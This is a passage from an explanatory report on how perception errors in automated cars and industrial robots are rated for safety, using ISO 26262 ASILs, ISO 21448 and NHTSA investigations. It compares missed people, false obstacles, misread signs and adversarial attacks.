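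Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list the grades. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries the victim may not survive), exposure from E1 (very low) to E4 (high), and controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The higher the level, the more rigorous the development has to be. If no rating is zero, the standard's table amounts to adding up the three numbers:

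7 = ASIL A, 8 = ASIL B, 9 = ASIL C, 10 = ASIL D

A hazard with a total of 6 or less gets no ASIL, only the label QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary good practice is enough.

Failing to detect a pedestrian on a city street might rate S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10, or ASIL D. If between 90% and 99% of drivers could still brake in time, controllability would improve to C2 and the hazard would drop to ASIL C. The rating therefore depends heavily on the assumed driver. Becker and colleagues found that the skill of trained bus drivers offset the extra danger from standing passengers and crowded streets. They warn that this may not hold at Levels 4 and 5, where there may be no trained operator.

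The assumption can also be too optimistic when there is a driver. NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot and found that its checks on driver attention were too weak for how much the system encouraged drivers to trust it. In some of the crashes, drivers appeared to have stopped paying attention to driving.

Exposure describes how often a situation arises, not how often the software fails in it, and the two are easily confused. Becker and colleagues note that an average car seldom crosses railway tracks, but a bus may cross them on every run. Similarly, a robotaxi that works the same few streets may repeatedly meet a junction that its software misreads. An ASIL therefore indicates how hard developers should work to prevent a failure, but it doesn't predict how many people the failure will hurt.

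### Dangerous errors without a fault

A network can label a pedestrian as a pole even when the system has no fault of the kind ISO 26262 covers. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such errors, along with incomplete specifications and misuse that developers could reasonably foresee. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that developers must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable, for example because it is no greater than the risk from a competent human driver.

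ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for AI components, mainly those that use machine learning. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. ISO has marked both documents for revision.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to different conclusions about the same feature. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm analysed a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the feature may switch on where the driver still needs to steer. Under ISO 26262 they rated this error QM because a Level 2 driver remains responsible. That rating relies on the driver even though the feature lets the driver take their hands off the wheel. Their ISO 21448 analysis found that the same error could cause severe injuries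 (S2) and was only "normally controllable" (C2), so it needed further safeguards.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. It would presumably cover graffiti on a stop sign, but the same marks painted to fool cars would come under a separate security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, even though the network receives the same picture in both cases.

### Errors that last and errors that repeat

Two factors deserve more weight for labels than the three scales give them. One is whether the error persists, since a wrong label that disappears before the car has to act does no harm. The other is whether every car running the same software makes the same mistake. A rough formula includes both:

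harm per year ≈ miles driven × errors per mile × chance that nothing corrects the error in time × average harm

An error is less likely to be corrected in time if it persists, and a larger fleet encounters it more often because it drives more miles. If an error occurs once every 10 million miles, a hundred test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would encounter it about once every 1,000 days, so the developer might never see it before release. Three million cars averaging 30 miles a day would encounter it nine times a day.

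Every car running a particular software version might misclassify a lorry with an unusual paint scheme until the developer sends out a correction, whereas human drivers wouldn't all make the same mistake. The correction can then reach all of those cars, which driver training could not do for human drivers. A shared problem can also extend across many models. According to NHTSA, Tesla's December 2023 recall applied to every Tesla model equipped with any version of Autopilot.

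### Six failures compared

The table applies these factors to six kinds of failure. The times are rough, and they assume ordinary town or motorway speeds.

| Failure | Likely harm | Time left to correct it | Other safeguards | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the path missed or mislabelled | Death or serious injury | About 1 to 5 seconds | Lidar, radar, emergency braking, driver | Strong that it kills; weak on which pixels were wrong |
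| Person unrecognised after contact | Much worse injuries | Unlimited if the car stays still | Staying still, remote staff | Strong, but from one crash |
| Stationary obstacle missed at speed | Death or serious injury, often to occupants | Under 7 seconds from 200 metres at 65 mph | Lidar, radar, driver | Moderate; several crashes still under investigation |
| Speed limit or signal misread | Usually none for a limit; death for a red light or stop sign | Often minutes for a limit, seconds for a signal | Map, driver, other road users | Strong that misreadings happen; weak that they have killed |
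| False obstacle | Usually none; death if the car stops on a fast road | About 1 to 3 seconds | Driver's accelerator, gap to the car behind | Strong for brief slowdowns; unresolved for deaths |
| Person labelled as a threat or target | Wrongful detention, injury or death | Seconds to hours | Human review, independent information | Strong for false alarms; disputed for strikes |

For cars, the most harmful failure is failing to recognise a person in the path. The consequences are severe, cars in cities are constantly in situations where the failure could happen, and there is little time to correct it. In Tempe, the software detected Elaine Herzberg but never labelled her a pedestrian. Wilkins, in *Terrifying Footage Shows Self-Driving Tesla Get Confused by the Sun*, describes a Tesla using FSD that hit a 71-year-old woman who had stopped to help at a crash. Glare is a plausible cause, but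 footage of the road does not show what the software registered.

Failing to recognise a stationary obstacle on a motorway is almost as harmful. It endangers fewer people on foot, but vehicles are travelling faster, and a supervising driver may need nearly five seconds of warning to react and stop.

Failing to recognise a person after contact is much rarer, but it still deserves early attention because the remedy is simple. In the Cruise crash, staying still would have prevented the dragging even if the software had never located the woman.

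Missing a stop sign should rank as more harmful than misreading a speed limit, even though the same network may read both signs. A car that reads 30 as 40 still brakes for traffic, but a car that misses a stop sign can drive straight into a crossing vehicle. On July 6, 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in New Jersey and hit a Honda Civic, fatally injuring the Civic's driver. Electrek matched the crash to a Tesla filing that shows driver assistance was engaged, but Tesla had redacted key data. The software may have missed the sign, detected it and driven on, or been a basic version of Autopilot that doesn't respond to stop signs.

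A person labelled as a threat has almost no way to correct the error. A pedestrian can sometimes jump clear of a car, which counts towards controllability, but someone on a target list doesn't know about the label. Only the people reviewing the label have any control, so the harm also depends on what they do.

Speed can matter more than the type of error. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026) covers Actually Smart Summon, which slowly drives a Tesla across a parking area with no one at the wheel. NHTSA opened its inquiry after multiple reports of crashes and incidents, and closed it after Tesla released six software updates.

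### Are false obstacles the lesser danger?

Many safety analyses treat a false obstacle as a smaller problem than a missed one. Pavlitska and colleagues, for example, rate false obstacles C2 because the "driver can possibly regain control", and conclude that implausible outputs have a relatively low impact on safety. But they rate deliberate attacks C3 because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. By the same reasoning, false obstacles in such a car would also be C3, which raises the hazard by one ASIL.

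Needless braking can also get a high rating in ordinary cars. Abbaspour and colleagues mention ratings of ASIL C for some kinds of unintended braking and ASIL D, the highest level, for certain kinds of unwanted deceleration. On a bus, hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor even if nothing is behind it.

The largest body of evidence comes from an inquiry that NHTSA opened in February 2022, after owners complained that Teslas using adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or FSD slowed sharply for no visible reason. The inquiry covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents, or one for every 27 cars. It closed the inquiry on June 29, 2026, according to its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), and Reuters reported the decision on July 2.

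NHTSA found no collisions or injuries among the reported braking incidents. A typical complaint described a car at highway speed losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers generally pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. Tesla released software updates to fix the problem in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

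Tesla's data also showed some behaviour that matched its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This counts against Elon Musk's argument that radar makes perception less reliable, because removing a noisy sensor should reduce false obstacles. It isn't proof, because complaints also rose after publicity, including the opening of the inquiry.

If none of *n* independent events leads to a crash, we can be about 95% confident that the true crash rate is below 3/*n*. For 25,900 incidents, that limit is about one crash per 8,600 incidents. Suppose a missed obstacle leads to a crash one time in ten, and the crashes are equally bad. False obstacles would then have to be more than 860 times as common as missed ones to do the same total harm. That could happen in a car that follows the braking rule described earlier and brakes even when an obstacle is very unlikely. But the complaints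 are not a random sample, and someone involved in a serious crash may never file one.

The result also applies only to short slowdowns. If a car travelling at 65 mph loses 20 mph in two seconds, and its driver then accelerates back to 65 at 2 metres per second squared, a vehicle behind whose driver does not react and stays at 65 mph gains about 29 metres. With a two-second gap, or 58 metres, that vehicle would not hit the car. With a one-second gap, it would just about touch.

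If the car instead stops in its lane, a vehicle approaching at 65 mph closes the gap at that full speed. The approaching vehicle then has more than ten times as much kinetic energy per kilogram, relative to the car, as it would at a speed difference of 20 mph. The danger also lasts as long as the car stays there.

### Two Teslas stopped on freeways

Two months after NHTSA closed its inquiry, news reports linked driver assistance to two deaths of this kind. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using FSD/Autopilot* describes a 2020 Model 3 that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida on the night of October 6, 2025. A lorry tried to avoid the car but clipped the back and pushed it into another lorry, and the Tesla's driver died. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped.

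*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) also describes a crash in Mesa, Arizona, shortly after 3 a.m. on October 31, 2025. A Ford pickup hit the back of another stationary 2020 Model 3 on the Loop 202 freeway, and the Tesla's driver died.

Electrek matched both crashes to reports Tesla filed with NHTSA. Tesla listed the speed in each as 0 mph and driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died* explains that manufacturers must report a crash if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The filings alone therefore don't establish what made the cars stop. Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area.

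Either a false obstacle or a driver who fell ill or asleep could explain both crashes. Some driver-assistance systems stop the car when the driver stops responding, and Electrek acknowledges that a medical event would fit the Florida crash. At the rate of slowing in the example above, a stop from 65 mph takes about six and a half seconds. An alert driver would normally have pressed the accelerator by then, as the drivers in NHTSA's inquiry did. An incapacitated driver is therefore at least as plausible as a false obstacle, though perhaps both played a part.

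NHTSA's inquiry did not cover 2020 cars, so its finding of no collisions neither contradicts the two deaths nor clears those cars. Lawsuits may reveal more about unexpected braking in general. Gizmodo reports a class action against Tesla and a separate case in Australia, where the judge suggested appointing an independent auditor to examine Tesla's internal engineering systems.

The common view therefore holds when the car brakes briefly and the driver is alert, but not when the car stops on a fast road, especially at night or with nobody able to override it. Developers can reduce this danger without missing more obstacles by having the car slow gently first and requiring much stronger evidence before it stays stopped in a live lane.

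### The robot and the box of peppers

In November 2023 an industrial robot killed a man in his 40s at a vegetable packing plant in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots and was checking the machine. Police said the robot appeared to have identified him as a box, according to a Yonhap news agency report in The Korea Times (2023). The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* adds that problems with the robot's sensor had delayed the test by two days.

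Within a day or so, police gave a different account. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) quotes the head of investigations at the local station, who said the robot "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets" and was not an advanced AI machine. Another police official, speaking anonymously, said security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. The official said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

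On that account, the sensor may have detected the box correctly. Nothing suggests that the machine could recognise a person, so it was not choosing between "box" and "person". Kim reports in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* that early evidence pointed towards human error more than a problem with the machine. Police were still checking for defects at the time, so the cause was not settled.

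Similar deaths have happened with no image recognition involved. WorkSafe's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes how a palletising robot's arm trapped a man in an Australian fertiliser factory after he accidentally triggered a light sensor. He had entered the fenced area while the robot still had power, and a gap in the fence let people in without activating any safety device. NIOSH's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* reports that a platform came down on a worker in a US meat-packing plant after his foot tripped a light sensor. A proper fence and a switch that cuts the power would protect workers better than a more accurate classifier would.

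Despite the correction, AI Incident Database's *Incident 599* still gives the original explanation, saying the death reportedly occurred when the robot "failed to differentiate the man from the boxes". The entry links to two early news stories, and an automatic classifier has filed the case under AI that lacks capability or robustness. Anyone who uses such records to count deaths from misclassification would probably include this one, even though misclassification didn't cause it.

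### Attacks and accidents in the record

None of the crashes, recalls or false gun alarms described so far involved a known attempt to fool the perception system. Researchers carried out the known attacks on production cars, and most of the ones Wang and colleagues tried failed.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from US crash reports and California records of human takeovers that perception and classification errors are the main technical failures. The paper gives the wrong month for the Tempe crash, so its counts may be unreliable too. Such records also depend heavily on what companies choose to report.

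This does not show that attacks pose little risk, because crash investigators can only count attacks they recognise. Suppose they examine 1,000 crashes and find no attack. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% of crashes if they recognise every attack, but 3% if they recognise only one in ten. They could easily miss that many, because someone can peel off a sticker before the police arrive, a projected sign leaves no trace, and the car's log may contain the wrong label without the picture that produced it.

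Past frequency is also a weaker guide to attacks than to weather, because a working attack can spread quickly once people know about it. An attacker can also choose the conditions that make an error most harmful, such as a busy junction where the car has little time to recover. An attack that fools one car may fool every car with the same software.

Security engineers therefore rate a threat by its impact and feasibility, without waiting for incidents. Pavlitska and colleagues give a high overall risk to a sticker that makes a network label a vehicle as empty road. They rate its impact as high and its feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close. An object with an implausible shape gets a medium rating because monitoring software could detect it. These ratings are expert judgements, and the tests on production cars suggest that medium feasibility may currently be too high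 for stickers.

For carmakers, natural errors deserve most of the effort now, because they are already hurting people and because better cameras, extra sensors and cautious braking also make some attacks harder. Deception matters more where someone gains directly from a wrong label, such as a student hiding a gun from a school camera or an opposing army disguising a missile launcher. Developers of those systems should plan for deception even if their records contain no cases of it.
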